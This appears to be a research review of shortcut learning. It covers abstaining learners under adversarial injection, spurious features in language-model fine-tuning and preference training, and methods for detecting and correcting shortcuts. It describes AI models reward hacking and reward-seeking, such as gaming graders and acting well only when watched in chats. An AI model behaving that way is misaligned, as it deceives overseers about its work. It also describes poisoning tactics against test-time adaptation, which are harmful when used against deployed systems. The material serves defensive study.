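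Suppose every bottle with a base above some unknown thickness is glass and the rest are plastic. A learner that abstains whenever a base falls between the thickest known plastic one and the thinnest known glass one never makes a mistake, and the attacker's bottles can only narrow this gap. The $i$-th ordinary bottle falls into the gap with probability at most $2/i$, so the learner abstains on fewer than 20 of 10,000 ordinary bottles on average. A learner that had to answer every time would not be protected, because the attacker could keep choosing bottles from the gap.

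The same approach would help against a planted cue. If both "thick base means glass" and "a sticker means glass" fit the data, the learner would abstain on a stickered bottle with a thin base, and the correct label would then eliminate one of the rules. But nobody can check every rule that a large network could have learned.

For more complex classes, the guarantees depend on whether the distribution of ordinary inputs is known. *Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* (Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) gives a method for when it is known. With $d=4$ and 10,000 inputs, the method makes at most 128 mistakes and abstains on an average of at most two ordinary inputs.

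If the learner doesn't know the distribution of ordinary inputs, the attacker can imitate it. Edelman and Goel (2026), in *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections*, prove that the combined number of mistakes and costly abstentions over $T$ inputs must grow at least as fast as $\sqrt{T}$ for some classes with a VC dimension of only 1. Their proof divides the stream into about $\sqrt{T}$ blocks, only one of which is ordinary, and the learner can't tell which. Blanchard and colleagues determine the best possible trade-off when the attacker fixes all the inserted inputs in advance. For any $\alpha$ from 0 up to 1, a learner can keep its mistakes to the order of $T^{\alpha}$ if it accepts about $dT^{1-\alpha}$ abstentions on ordinary inputs.

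Their bounds for linear classifiers with $p$ input dimensions include a term proportional to $p^5$ when the attacker reacts to the learner. At $p=10$, $p^5$ is 100,000, so the guarantee is of little use for short streams.

Abstention also makes a new guarantee possible for linear rules in the plane. Edelman and Goel give a learner whose combined error grows roughly as $T^{2/3}$, so the error as a fraction of the stream tends to zero. This doesn't contradict the negative result by Blum and colleagues. An attacker may still succeed against one chosen input, but Edelman and Goel bound the total error over the stream, and inserting many examples to cause a single mistake adds little to that total.

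These results assume that every label is correct. Heinzler (2025), in *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings*, corrected some arguments in the 2023 work and extended the approach to labels that flip at random, though only for threshold rules and a known input distribution. In expectation, the extended method makes at most one more mistake than the true rule makes because of the noise. But if 10% of labels are wrong, the bound allows about 5,600 abstentions in 10,000 inputs, and about 28,000 in a million, which is under 3%.

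### Poisoning test-time adaptation

The stream guarantees above rely on the model eventually seeing true labels. Test-time adaptation has no true labels, which gives an attacker two other ways to influence the model.

One way to do this is through the batch means and standard deviations that Tent and similar methods use for rescaling, which let one user's inputs affect everyone else's predictions. Suppose a tenth of a batch comes from an attacker and lies three standard deviations above the rest in some channel. After rescaling, the other inputs average −0.22 instead of 0, and their spread shrinks by about a quarter. This can change predictions before any weights are updated. Averaging the batch's mean and variance equally with stored values would reduce the shift to about −0.13, but it would also correct the mean only halfway when the lighting really changed.

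The other is through the weight updates. In the linear model of entropy minimisation, suppose the classifier gives a bottle a 90% probability of being glass because of its thick base. If the bottle also has a sticker, whose weight is still zero, one update raises that weight by about $0.20\eta$, where $\eta$ is the step size. An attacker who puts stickers only on glass can therefore teach the model a new cue without any labels. Discarding uncertain or wrong predictions wouldn't prevent this, because the model's predictions on these bottles are confident and mostly correct. Putting stickers on an equal number of bottles that the model confidently classifies as plastic would cancel the effect.

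## Do language models learn shortcuts from correct training data?

Language models can learn shortcuts from correctly labelled text. The clearest evidence comes from fine-tuning experiments in which researchers controlled which features appeared with the correct answer. Most of these experiments used fixed datasets, so they show what a model could learn from a single adaptation window.

The environment of a text includes its language, format, topic and length, and the people who write to the model. A question can have the same answer whether it is asked in English or Spanish, or as free text or multiple choice. In reinforcement learning, the environment also includes signs that a program will grade the output.

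*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) created a shortcut by filtering restaurant reviews. The researchers kept only positive reviews that mentioned the ambiance and negative reviews that didn't. A model trained on these reviews learned to predict a positive rating whenever "ambiance" appeared.

The format of training data can matter in a similar way. Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic and Redwood Research (2025) studied a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks and had begun to misbehave more widely. Safety training with chat-like prompts made it behave well in chat-like tests, but it still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. The safety training was consistent with a rule of behaving well only in chats.

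### Feature strength

Experiments from 2026 measured which of two features a language model uses when both always occur together in training. They covered 37 features of text, including language, the presence of code, emotional tone and lying. In one experiment, every passage in class X was Spanish code and every passage in class Y was English prose. Researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B, a small open-weight language model, to name the class. They then tested the model on Spanish prose and English code, and it classified them by language.

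To measure such preferences, take two features $A$ and $B$ and the two combinations missing from training. In each, the features point to different classes. Let $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ be the model's log-odds for the class that $A$ indicates. Their average is the *feature difference*:

$$D(A,B) = \frac{\ell_1+\ell_2}{2} \approx s_A - s_B.$$

The researchers fitted one number $s$, the *feature strength*, to each feature so that the differences between strengths matched the measured values of $D$ as closely as possible. Chess ratings work similarly, in that the gap between two players' ratings predicts the result. Suppose the log-odds in favour of language are 4 for Spanish prose and 6 for English code. Then $D$ is their average, 5, or odds of about 150 to 1.

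The researchers tested 663 pairs of features, each with both possible pairings of their values. The strengths predicted the winner 92.4% of the time for pairs left out of the fit. The ranking was similar in other models, and mostly the same features won in a chat format.

They also trained *probes*, linear classifiers that read a model's internal activations without changing its weights. Suppose feature $A$ shifts the average activations by $+\mathbf a$ or $-\mathbf a$, and $B$ by $+\mathbf b$ or $-\mathbf b$. A simple probe trained on the two combinations $\mathbf a+\mathbf b$ and $-(\mathbf a+\mathbf b)$ points along $\mathbf a+\mathbf b$. Its score on a passage with $A$ present and $B$ absent is then

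$$(\mathbf a+\mathbf b)\cdot(\mathbf a-\mathbf b)=\|\mathbf a\|^2-\|\mathbf b\|^2.$$

The probe therefore relies more on whichever feature changes the activations more. The tint had the same kind of advantage in the bottle regression because of its scale. Fine-tuning fit this pattern less closely, and small inserted marks often had far more influence than their effect on the activations would suggest.

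Language and leetspeak (spelling with numbers in place of some letters) were among the strongest features. Lying, harmful advice and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false claim) were among the weakest. After training on emotional passages that contained lies and unemotional passages that were true, the model grouped an unemotional passage in which every sentence was false with the true ones, at odds of about 270 to 1. A developer trying to build a lie detector this way would have built a detector of emotional language. In a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, the safety-related features were stronger, especially harmfulness.

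Counterexamples helped, but did not always overcome the shortcut. The researchers added one of the missing combinations to the training data, labelled by the weaker feature, and tested the model on the other missing combination. This worked for 69% of feature pairs but failed systematically when the features' strengths differed by more than about 12.7. In a separate test, the result depended on the number of counterexamples, not their share of the data. In the regression and the XOR model, by contrast, their share determined how long the shortcut lasted.

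Giving each feature a single strength is also a simplification. A model trained to separate confident, happy passages from hedged, sad ones learned mood, but one trained to separate confident, sad passages from hedged, happy ones learned confidence. When two features were about equally strong, about 40% of fine-tuning runs produced a model that gave nearly the same answer to everything. AI agents did most of the work, and the researchers did not review the code in detail. They estimated about an 80% chance that the overall account is right.

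### Comparing three training methods

The choice of training method may also affect which shortcuts a model learns. Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, compared three common methods:

- **Supervised fine-tuning (SFT)** trains the model to reproduce a correct response.
- **Direct preference optimisation (DPO)** uses pairs of responses and raises the probability of the better one relative to the worse one.
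- **Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO)** uses individual responses marked as good or bad.

They applied each method to three Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters. The tasks were arithmetic word problems, questions about a document, and writing under constraints such as a maximum sentence length. In each training set, either 10% or 90% of the examples had a spurious pattern. For instance, dates might appear in correct answers but not incorrect ones, or the correct answers to arithmetic problems might all lie between 1 and 5.

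The table gives accuracy averaged over the three models, first with 10% and then with 90% spurious data.

| Task and spurious pattern | SFT | DPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic: certain words in correct answers | 55.1% → 56.7% | 77.5% → 78.1% | 80.2% → 80.7% |
| Arithmetic: correct answers from 1 to 5 | 53.8% → 64.3% | 78.7% → 77.9% | 80.0% → 75.1% |
| Documents: a date in correct answers | 39.9% → 42.3% | 31.1% → 30.2% | 30.4% → 31.7% |
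| Documents: answers only in the last 70% of the text | 43.9% → 32.0% | 30.5% → 30.1% | 30.2% → 29.0% |
| Documents: correct response always "no answer" | 46.5% → 10.8% | 30.9% → 28.4% | 30.7% → 20.0% |
| Writing: a vocabulary of three words | 38.5% → 32.9% | 40.1% → 37.1% | 38.4% → 39.9% |

DPO and KTO did better on arithmetic at both levels. SFT usually did better on documents, but it also had the two largest drops there. A developer who expects strong spurious patterns might therefore choose a different method from one who looks only at accuracy with mild patterns. On two further writing tasks, average accuracy never exceeded 13.3%, so those results are weak evidence about shortcuts.

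The models may have learned the patterns even in the many rows with small changes, because the test measured only correctness. A model could learn to put a date in every answer and still answer correctly. Shuieh and colleagues didn't train models without any spurious data, so the harm from the first 10% is unknown.

DPO and KTO may have been stable partly because they used fewer passes through the data and lower learning rates. SFT made three passes at a learning rate of 0.00002, while DPO made one at 0.000003 and KTO made one at 0.000005. Models that changed less would keep more of their original behaviour, good or bad.

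### Why unlimited preference data can still leave a shortcut

Moya and colleagues (2026) analysed preference training in which every preference correctly favours the better response and the data are unlimited. As *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) summarises it, their analysis treats a response as a set of fixed features, some causal (core) and some spurious. Training changes only the weights on these features, and only slightly. Even under these favourable conditions, the trained model still gives weight to spurious features.

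The reason is visible in one training step. For a pair of responses, let $d_c$ and $d_s$ be the differences between the preferred and rejected response in a core and a spurious feature. Let $w_c$ and $w_s$ be the weights that training has added so far. With the scale of the loss set to 1, the margin is $m=w_cd_c+w_sd_s$ and the DPO loss is $\log(1+e^{-m})$. While margins are small, an average step changes the spurious weight by approximately

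$$\Delta w_s \approx \eta\left(\frac{\mathbb E[d_s]}{2}-\frac{w_c\,\mathbb E[d_cd_s]}{4}-\frac{w_s\,\mathbb E[d_s^2]}{4}\right).$$

The term with $\mathbb E[d_s]$ is the *mean bias*. If better responses are usually longer, length gains weight from the first step. For example, suppose the preferred response is better by 0.5 or 1.5, equally often, and that $d_s$ is independently $+1$ in 90% of pairs and $-1$ in the rest. After one step, the spurious weight is 0.8 times the core weight. The model then misranks pairs in which the quality difference is 0.5 and the spurious feature favors the worse response. These make up 5% of the training pairs, but would make up 45% of pairs if the correlation between the spurious feature and quality later reversed.

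The term with $\mathbb E[d_cd_s]$ is *leakage* from the core feature, which can occur even without a mean bias. Suppose that responses that win by 1.5 always have more of the spurious feature, those that win by 0.5 always have less, and the average of $d_s$ is zero. Once the core feature has some weight, the model is more confident about the pairs with the 1.5 margin, so the pairs with the 0.5 margin contribute larger gradients and the model learns to prefer responses with less of the spurious feature. More data of the same kind would only make the estimates of these averages more precise.

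The last term pulls the spurious weight back towards zero. Moya and colleagues strengthen it with *tie training*, which adds pairs of equally good responses and either labels one the winner at random or includes the pair in both orders. In such a pair $d_c=0$, and random labels make the average of $d_s$ zero, so only the last term remains. The developer doesn't need to know which spurious features exist, provided that the tied responses differ in them. The training data must still include some ordinary preferences, because ties can't teach the model what makes a response better.

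Moya and colleagues also tested models that don't satisfy the theory's assumption of fixed features. With the spurious correlations reversed, a neural network trained on ordinary preferences was right about 25% of the time, whether it had 2,000 or 128,000 training pairs. When a quarter of the training pairs were ties, accuracy reached about 70% once there were 32,000 pairs in total.

They then fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small language model, to recommend one of two hotels. Price, location, star rating and amenities determined which hotel was better. In the training data, irrelevant details such as the street number had a correlation of 0.99 with quality. For the rows with ties, they added 30% near-ties to the ordinary preferences.

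| Training data | Correlation kept | Correlation removed | Correlation reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary preferences | 92% | 74% | 64% |
| Plus ties with similar irrelevant details | 91% | 82% | 77% |
| Plus ties with very different irrelevant details | 92% | 83% | 87% |

Both sets with ties contained the same amount of data, so the extra examples alone can't explain why ties with very different details worked better.

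The claim that more data doesn't help applies to limited training on strict preferences, where judges always prefer the better response. This is the more likely situation in a short online update. In the example with a 90% link, a linear model trained indefinitely without a penalty would approach the max-margin rule, which gives the spurious feature no weight, but it would do so slowly, as in the tasks studied by Nagarajan and colleagues. The spurious weight would also disappear if judges sometimes preferred the worse response, with a probability given by the logistic function of the true difference in quality, and the model trained to convergence on unlimited data. The model would then have the same form as the process that produced the labels.

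Tie training also needs a judge who can recognise equally good responses. If the judge values one unit of a spurious feature as much as $k$ units of quality, the pairs they consider tied satisfy $d_c=-k\,d_s$. Training on many of these pairs pulls the model towards the judge's own bias, $w_s=k\,w_c$. Tie training can therefore make a model less biased than its ordinary training data, but not less biased than the judge who selects the ties.

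Two methods adapt these ideas to practical limits. When only some ties can be used in training, *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) picks the ones that should most reduce reliance on spurious features. *Style-Debiased DPO* adds preference pairs whose bias cancels the existing mean bias. This does not remove the leakage term, so the method also has to limit how far training goes.

### Cues shared by every environment

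Reinforcement learning often uses many environments, which can discourage shortcuts that work in only one. An agent rewarded for collecting a coin that always lies at the right end of a level may learn to run right. Moving the coin gives the agent counterexamples. But some cues exist in every environment, and the most general one is what the grader rewards. If the grader always rewards the intended behaviour, "do the task as intended" and "do what the grader rewards" earn the same reward in every environment.

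Researchers call the second rule *reward-seeking*. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (2026) distinguishes it from *reward hacking*, in which a model earns a high reward by doing something its designers didn't intend. For example, a model might consider writing code that merely passes the tests, conclude that a grader would notice, and solve the problem properly instead. This model would be reward-seeking without reward hacking, and a check of its output would find nothing wrong.

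Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) introduces a mathematical framework for measuring what makes some traits more common during reinforcement learning. *Physics of RL* uses a toy model to propose that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. In that model, enough variety can make reward-seeking dominate even if it starts out very rare.

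A small calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose training divides its time equally among $N$ environments. In each one, a local trick and reward-seeking both earn full reward, while the default behaviour earns none. Let $a$ and $b$ be the probabilities of the trick and of reward-seeking, each divided by the probability of the default, with starting values $a_0$ and $b_0$. Each step of a standard policy-gradient method raises a rewarded strategy's score in proportion to its current probability. Reward-seeking gains from every environment, but a trick gains only from its own, which gives

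$$N\left(\frac{1}{a_0}-\frac{1}{a}\right)=\frac{1}{b_0}-\frac{1}{b}.$$

In the long run, reward-seeking dominates if $N>a_0/b_0$. If local tricks start out 1,000 times as likely as reward-seeking, this requires more than 1,000 environments. The calculation assumes that reward-seeking works equally well in every environment and that learning it in one carries over fully to the others. The intended behaviour is also common to all environments, so it gains the same advantage over local tricks. The variety of environments alone therefore doesn't determine whether the model learns the intended behaviour or reward-seeking.

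To separate the two, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, changed what a model believed about its grader. They fine-tuned one copy on invented documents, such as news articles and textbooks, which implied that the grader rewarded one coding style while users or developers preferred another. A second copy trained on documents with the preferences swapped. For a style $f$ and its opposite $\neg f$, the measure is

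$$\text{grader gap}=\text{rate}_f(G_f,D_{\neg f})-\text{rate}_f(G_{\neg f},D_f),$$

where $G$ is the grader's preference and $D$ that of the other party. If the first copy uses style $f$ in 80% of its programs and the second in 30%, the gap is 50 percentage points. Comparing two copies helps to rule out the possibility that the documents merely made one style more familiar.

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 without safety training, saved at different stages of one reinforcement-learning run. The grader gap tended to rise over the run. Gaps between parties other than the grader stayed small and changed less, so a general increase in the model's response to the documents is unlikely to explain the rise. In a test where the model had to promise not to use a restricted tool that it needed for its task, the late version's honesty depended much more on its beliefs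 about the grader than the early version's did.

The researchers also checked the measure on models whose training they knew. gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, learned to hack rewards during further training, and its average grader gap for one coding style rose from 33 to 86 points. The gap changed far less for Kimi K2.5, which had learned reward hacking less thoroughly. The measure therefore appears to detect reward-seeking. But the o3 experiment didn't vary the number of environments, so it doesn't test the hypothesis about variety.

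*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the procedure on versions of Olmo 3, an open model, from before and after reinforcement learning and did not find the effect. This was one person's course project, and the model and its training differed from o3's, so the two results don't necessarily conflict. Together they suggest that reinforcement learning doesn't always make a model noticeably reward-seeking.

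### Steering what the model learns

When developers know the unwanted feature but can't collect counterexamples, they can try to change what the model learns from the same data. *Inoculation prompting* adds an instruction during training that asks for the unwanted behaviour, then removes it during use. If the instruction already makes the behaviour likely, training changes the weights less. For a yes-or-no trait with probability $p$, the gradient on its log-odds is $1-p$, so raising $p$ from 0.5 to 0.99 with an instruction cuts that gradient to a fiftieth.

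In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained a model on responses that were all in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training prompt told the model that it always speaks Spanish, the model learned to use capitals but still answered in English once the instruction was removed. In the experiments by Hubinger and colleagues, an instruction that presented reward hacking as acceptable limited how far the model generalised from hacking to other misbehaviour. The model still hacked in over 99% of cases, but its wider misbehaviour fell by 75–90%.

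Naming the wanted feature in the prompt can also help. In the feature-strength experiments, fine-tuned models usually shifted towards the named feature. Probe results hardly changed, because the instruction altered the model's answer much more than its internal representation of the passage.

*Concept ablation fine-tuning*, which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, works on that internal representation. Researchers first find a direction $\mathbf v$, of length 1, that represents an unwanted concept in the model's activations $\mathbf h$. During fine-tuning, they remove it:

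$$\mathbf h'=\mathbf h-(\mathbf v\cdot\mathbf h)\,\mathbf v.$$

Training can't lower the loss by using information that lies only along this direction, so it has to use something else. After training, the researchers restore the direction for normal use. They tested the method on a model whose fine-tuning on insecure code had led it to give harmful answers to unrelated questions. The method cut these answers about tenfold without hurting performance on the training task.

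Both methods depend on finding the right target. People can't write an instruction about a cue they haven't noticed, and removing one direction from the activations won't stop the model from using a cue that is also encoded elsewhere in them. Removing that direction can also discard useful information if the core feature shares it. In a live stream, a new cue could affect several updates before anyone identified it.

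### Evidence from deployed models

No published case appears to show a deployed language model learning a temporary cue from updates on correctly labelled live data. In a related case, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, in April 2025 because the update flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI reported that it had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that such ratings can favour agreeable answers.

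These ratings came from live use, but users can approve of wrong answers, so the ratings weren't correct labels in the sense used here. OpenAI also made several changes at once and trained the update before releasing it. The case shows that user feedback can contribute to a harmful change in a widely used model, but it doesn't isolate a shortcut learned from correct data.

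## How can a shortcut be found and corrected while the model is being updated?

To find a shortcut, developers need inputs on which the core feature and the spurious feature point to different answers. If they know the spurious feature, they can often make such inputs by editing images. Otherwise, they must first search for candidate features, and existing search methods produce many false positives. Once they know the feature, a few dozen counterexamples can greatly weaken the shortcut.

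### Why loss and recent accuracy can't reveal a shortcut

The loss won't reveal a shortcut that fits the adaptation window well, because it only measures that fit. Zhang and colleagues showed this by training a ResNet-18 on the ten classes of CIFAR-10, using ordinary pictures for the first 30 epochs (passes through the data). They then brightened a 4×4-pixel patch in the lower-right corner of every automobile picture in the training set, left the labels unchanged and continued training. Over the next 20 epochs, the training loss kept falling, but average accuracy on automobiles without the patch dropped from 89.6% to 61.7%. The network had probably learned to treat a missing patch as evidence against "automobile".

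Other signs of healthy training, such as shrinking changes to the weights, have the same weakness. Let $L$ be the loss on data without the spurious link, and suppose that the link adds a constant $b$ to its gradient. Zhang and colleagues prove that, for a simple bowl-shaped loss and small enough steps, training settles where

$$\nabla L(\theta) + b = 0.$$

The best weights have $\nabla L(\theta) = 0$, so training settles at different weights whenever $b$ isn't zero. The weights then stop changing, just as they would if the model had learned the right rule.

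Testing on held-out recent data won't reveal a shortcut if those data contain the same link between the shortcut and the label. The PadChest network passed such a test, and a classifier that doesn't use the image at all can score well on the next examples in a stream. Accuracy falls once the link breaks, but by then the model is already making mistakes.

Worst-group accuracy on recent data can reveal a shortcut earlier if someone suspects the right feature and the data contain enough counterexamples. If 5% of a day's 1,000 bottle pictures are counterexamples, there are about 50, which is enough for a rough estimate. At 0.1% there would be about one, which is too few.

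### Adding or removing a known cue

When the window has too few counterexamples, developers can make their own. Zhang and colleagues took 9,000 test pictures of things other than automobiles, ran the network on each with and without the patch, and counted how often the prediction changed:

$$S = \Pr\big[f(x_{\text{patch}}) \neq f(x_{\text{clean}})\big].$$

This *shortcut sensitivity* averaged 0.012 before training with the patch and 0.335 after. The earlier network serves as a baseline because any edit can change a few predictions, even if the model has learned nothing about it. In preliminary runs, a fainter patch raised sensitivity by 0.127 and a brighter one by 0.418.

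A low score doesn't rule out a shortcut, since $S$ counts only changed answers. In the noisy bottle example, suppose the tint indicates the correct material in 85% of cases and the base does in 90%. The best rule then always gives the answer the base indicates, so $S$ is zero. But switching the light from white to yellow raises the predicted probability that a thin-based bottle is glass from 2% to 39%, and if another bottle hid the base, the tint would determine the answer. Measuring the change in probability would reveal this reliance on the tint.

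The test also requires an edit that changes only the cue. A tint is easy to add, but the view of a chest X-ray is harder to change on its own because it also affects how the heart looks.

### The Einstellung Rigidity Index

A model that keeps updating may rely on a cue more than a fresh model would, because of what it learned earlier. The Einstellung Rigidity Index, which Gu and Shi proposed in October 2025, measures this difference. Its name comes from the Einstellung effect in psychology, in which a familiar way of solving a problem keeps people from finding a better one. The index compares a continually trained model (CL) with a fresh model trained only on the new data (S), and has three components:

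- **Adaptation delay** is the number of epochs that the continual model needs to reach a chosen accuracy, minus the number that the fresh model needs.
- **Performance deficit** is the fresh model's final accuracy minus the continual model's, with the cue present.
- **Relative suboptimal feature reliance** is $\Delta_{CL} - \Delta_{S}$, where $\Delta$ is a model's accuracy with the cue present minus its accuracy with the cue masked.

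A strongly negative delay, a deficit of zero or less, and a positive relative reliance are warning signs of a shortcut when they occur together. They mean that the continual model learns faster than the fresh model and scores at least as well, but loses more accuracy when the cue disappears. This applies only if the cue helps the fresh model.

Gu and Shi tested the index on CIFAR-100. They trained a network on eight broad classes, then on four new ones, two of which had a magenta patch in the corner of every picture. Plain fine-tuning scored 60.0% with the patch visible and 69.5% with it masked by a black square, while the fresh model scored 62.8% and 60.8%. The relative reliance was therefore −9.5 − 2.0 = −11.5 percentage points, and it was also negative for the other four methods tested. The continual models mostly learned faster, but the patch hindered rather than helped them.

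The experiment shows how to calculate the index, but not that the index can detect a shortcut, because none of the models showed the warning pattern. The design may be part of the reason. Both marked classes had the same patch, so the models couldn't use it to tell those classes apart. The black square was also a new feature, and Gu and Shi don't report accuracy on the original pictures without the patch or the square.

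The index works only if someone knows the cue and can mask it, and training a fresh model for every window would take a lot of compute. The delay depends on the chosen accuracy and is undefined if a model never reaches it. The index can also miss a shortcut that both models learn. If the bottle plant's old classifier and a fresh one both relied entirely on the yellow lamp, their relative reliance would be zero.

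When the shortcut cue is unknown, Gu and Shi suggest masking the 2–5% of pixels that most influence the prediction, or swapping the background. They recommend masks of the same size in random places as a control. They haven't tested these methods, and warn that the masks can bias the result.

### Looking for fragile examples

A window may contain counterexamples that nobody has recognised. Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, proposes finding them by blurring the training pictures. A fully trained network classifies most pictures by a shared rule, which may be a shortcut. It has to memorise the exceptions, as in Puli and colleagues' experiment with noise, and Kumar argues that a memorised answer is more fragile than one based on the shared rule. The method therefore flags every training picture whose predicted class changes when blurred.

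On Waterbirds, the blur flagged 169 of the 240 counterexamples (70.4%), meaning birds on the unusual background. It also flagged 293 ordinary pictures, about 6% of them, so only 36.6% of the flagged pictures were counterexamples.

This list helped correct the shortcut even though it was imperfect. Kumar split each class into flagged and unflagged pictures and retrained the network from its original pretrained weights, sampling the four groups equally often. Worst-group accuracy rose from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% using groups based on the true backgrounds. False alarms do little harm here because they only cause some ordinary pictures to be sampled more often.

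The evidence comes from one dataset and a single run. The method also works only if the network has memorised the exceptions, and Kumar's preliminary tests suggest that it works less well earlier in training. A short online update, or one that uses each example only once, may therefore end too soon for the method to work. The blur also finds nothing if the window contains no counterexamples.

*Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) describes a search that also identifies the likely shortcut. It starts from images that are difficult for the model, which on most datasets include many counterexamples, and tests candidate features by editing them. On three datasets, 50–61% of the shortcuts it confirmed were real under a strict scoring rule and 61–67% under a lenient one. Under the strict rule, the search missed its pre-registered target of finding the true shortcut on at least four of five datasets. It did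 find the background in every Waterbirds run. It also confirmed the same edits when it used low confidence and disagreement between two networks instead of class labels, which could help when labels arrive late.

### Attribution maps

An *attribution map* colours the parts of a picture according to how much they contributed to a prediction. If the map for a picture of a bottle highlights the corner of the picture instead of the base of the bottle, the model may be using something in that corner as a shortcut.

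Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026), in *Learn to Rank*, tested their own attribution method on a planted shortcut. They fine-tuned a vision transformer for one epoch with a small white circle in every training picture of sunglasses. They chose sunglasses because the model's accuracy on that class was originally low, which made the effect easy to see. After fine-tuning, the model recognised 100% of the sunglasses pictures with a circle.

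A separate network produced the maps by ranking pixels so that removing the top-ranked ones quickly lowered the probability of the predicted class, and adding them to a blank picture quickly raised it. This network had been trained on the original transformer, and its first maps of the fine-tuned one highlighted the usual features of sunglasses. The highlights moved to the circle only after further training, of up to five steps, on the fine-tuned transformer's own responses. An explanation tool can therefore become outdated when the model is updated. Schinagl and colleagues show example pictures for this test but no error rate, so it isn't clear how often the method would find a shortcut or raise a false alarm.

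False alarms are a serious problem for older methods. *Feature salience* (Clark, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) trained networks to distinguish cats from dogs, with a translucent watermark on 80% of dogs and 20% of cats, on half of each, or on none. It then applied five common attribution methods to test pictures with and without the watermark. The watermark's presence in a picture explained more than 45% of the variation in how much importance the methods gave to that area, while whether the network had learned to associate the watermark with dogs explained at most 3%. The attribution maps highlighted the watermark even for networks that had never seen one in training, much as a simple edge detector would.

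Other work is more encouraging. *Hide and Seek* (2026) measures the importance of whole concepts instead of pixels. Across classifiers trained with shortcuts of 11 strengths, the importance of the real concepts fell as reliance on the shortcut grew, with correlations of 0.85 and 0.82 on two datasets. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, Bacha and George (2025) trace a prediction to regions of particular training images and report that this exposes patch shortcuts that conventional maps miss.

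Comparing models can also make a map more informative. Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026), in *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, divide each picture into a grid and rank the squares by importance for three models: the model under audit, one that predicts the suspected attribute, and one that predicts the label after training on data roughly balanced for that attribute. They subtract what the balanced model explains from the other two rankings and treat any remaining agreement as a sign of a shortcut. This may reduce the problem that Clark and colleagues found, since a mark that all three models highlight for its contrast would partly cancel out. But someone has to suspect the attribute, label it and have enough counterexamples to build the balanced dataset, and the same counterexamples could be used to correct the model directly.

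### Auditing the data

Developers can also look for a shortcut in the data before the model trains on them. Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI*, give each recorded attribute $A$ two scores, based on mutual information:

$$\text{utility} = I(A;Y), \qquad \text{detectability} = I(A;\hat A).$$

Utility is how much information the attribute gives about the label $Y$. For detectability, a network predicts the attribute from the input, and the score is how much information its prediction $\hat A$ gives about the true value. An attribute that scores highly on both could become a shortcut. If the label affects the image, as a disease can, a network might infer the attribute by recognising the disease. In that case, Drenkow and colleagues train a separate predictor for each label.

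They audited a collection of 25,331 skin pictures labelled as benign or malignant:

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Place on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

The pictures' original height and width ranked near the top even though the researchers had resized every picture to the same dimensions. They probably stand in for the camera or the clinic, which leaves other traces in a picture. Similarly, the time of day at the bottle plant could indicate the lamp, even if nobody had recorded the colour of the light.

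To estimate the possible damage, Drenkow and colleagues inserted an artificial mark with the same utility, trained a classifier, and reversed the link between mark and diagnosis in the test set. The AUC, the probability that the classifier ranks a random malignant case above a random benign one, fell by about 0.2. This is close to a worst case, because the mark was perfectly detectable.

An audit like this suits online adaptation because it can run on each window before the update. But it covers only recorded attributes, and an expert still has to decide which high-scoring attributes are legitimate, since a patient's age, for example, may be a real risk factor. Drenkow and colleagues don't report how often the audit misses a shortcut or raises a false alarm. In a small window, some attributes would also score highly by chance.

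*SPELUNKA* (2026) presents a method for finding attributes that nobody recorded. One model captions each picture, another extracts the objects and settings the caption mentions, and the method groups synonyms such as "TV" and "television". It then tests which of these attributes a vision-language model associates with a given query. The method can find a brick wall or a smartphone, but probably not the traces of a JPEG setting, which no caption would mention.

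### Correcting a known shortcut

Zhang and colleagues also tried to remove the automobile shortcut. They used five networks trained with different random seeds. The networks had an average sensitivity of 0.335 and an average accuracy of 48.3% on automobiles without the patch. Zhang and colleagues specified the error in advance and had chosen a patch brightness that would produce a strong shortcut.

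Each correction added 10, 50 or 200 pictures. About half were counterexamples, which showed other things with the patch and were correctly labeled. The rest showed automobiles without the patch. A matched control used the same pictures and labels without the patch, and a second control used randomly chosen pictures. Every update lasted five epochs and also replayed 5,000 other training pictures per epoch. A penalty discouraged large changes to the network's outputs.

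| Pictures added | Fall in sensitivity with counterexamples | Matched control | Random control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.137 | 0.088 | 0.084 |
| 50 | 0.234 | 0.087 | 0.092 |
| 200 | 0.277 | 0.078 | 0.081 |

Zhang and colleagues had chosen in advance to use 50 added pictures for their main comparison. With that number, sensitivity fell from 0.335 to about 0.101, and accuracy on automobiles rose from 48.3% to 80.5%. The advantage over the matched control was 0.146 (95% confidence interval 0.120 to 0.177) and appeared in all five networks. Adding more counterexamples improved the results further, but adding more ordinary pictures did not. With 200 added pictures, sensitivity was still about 0.058, almost five times that of a network that had never seen the patch.

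The rise in accuracy is harder to interpret. Unmarked automobiles alone could have caused it, and both the counterexample updates and the matched control included them, but Zhang and colleagues report the final accuracy only for the counterexample updates. They also don't specify whether the replayed automobiles had the patch. If those automobiles had it, the counterexamples had to offset thousands of pictures that supported the shortcut. If not, replay may explain why the controls improved at all.

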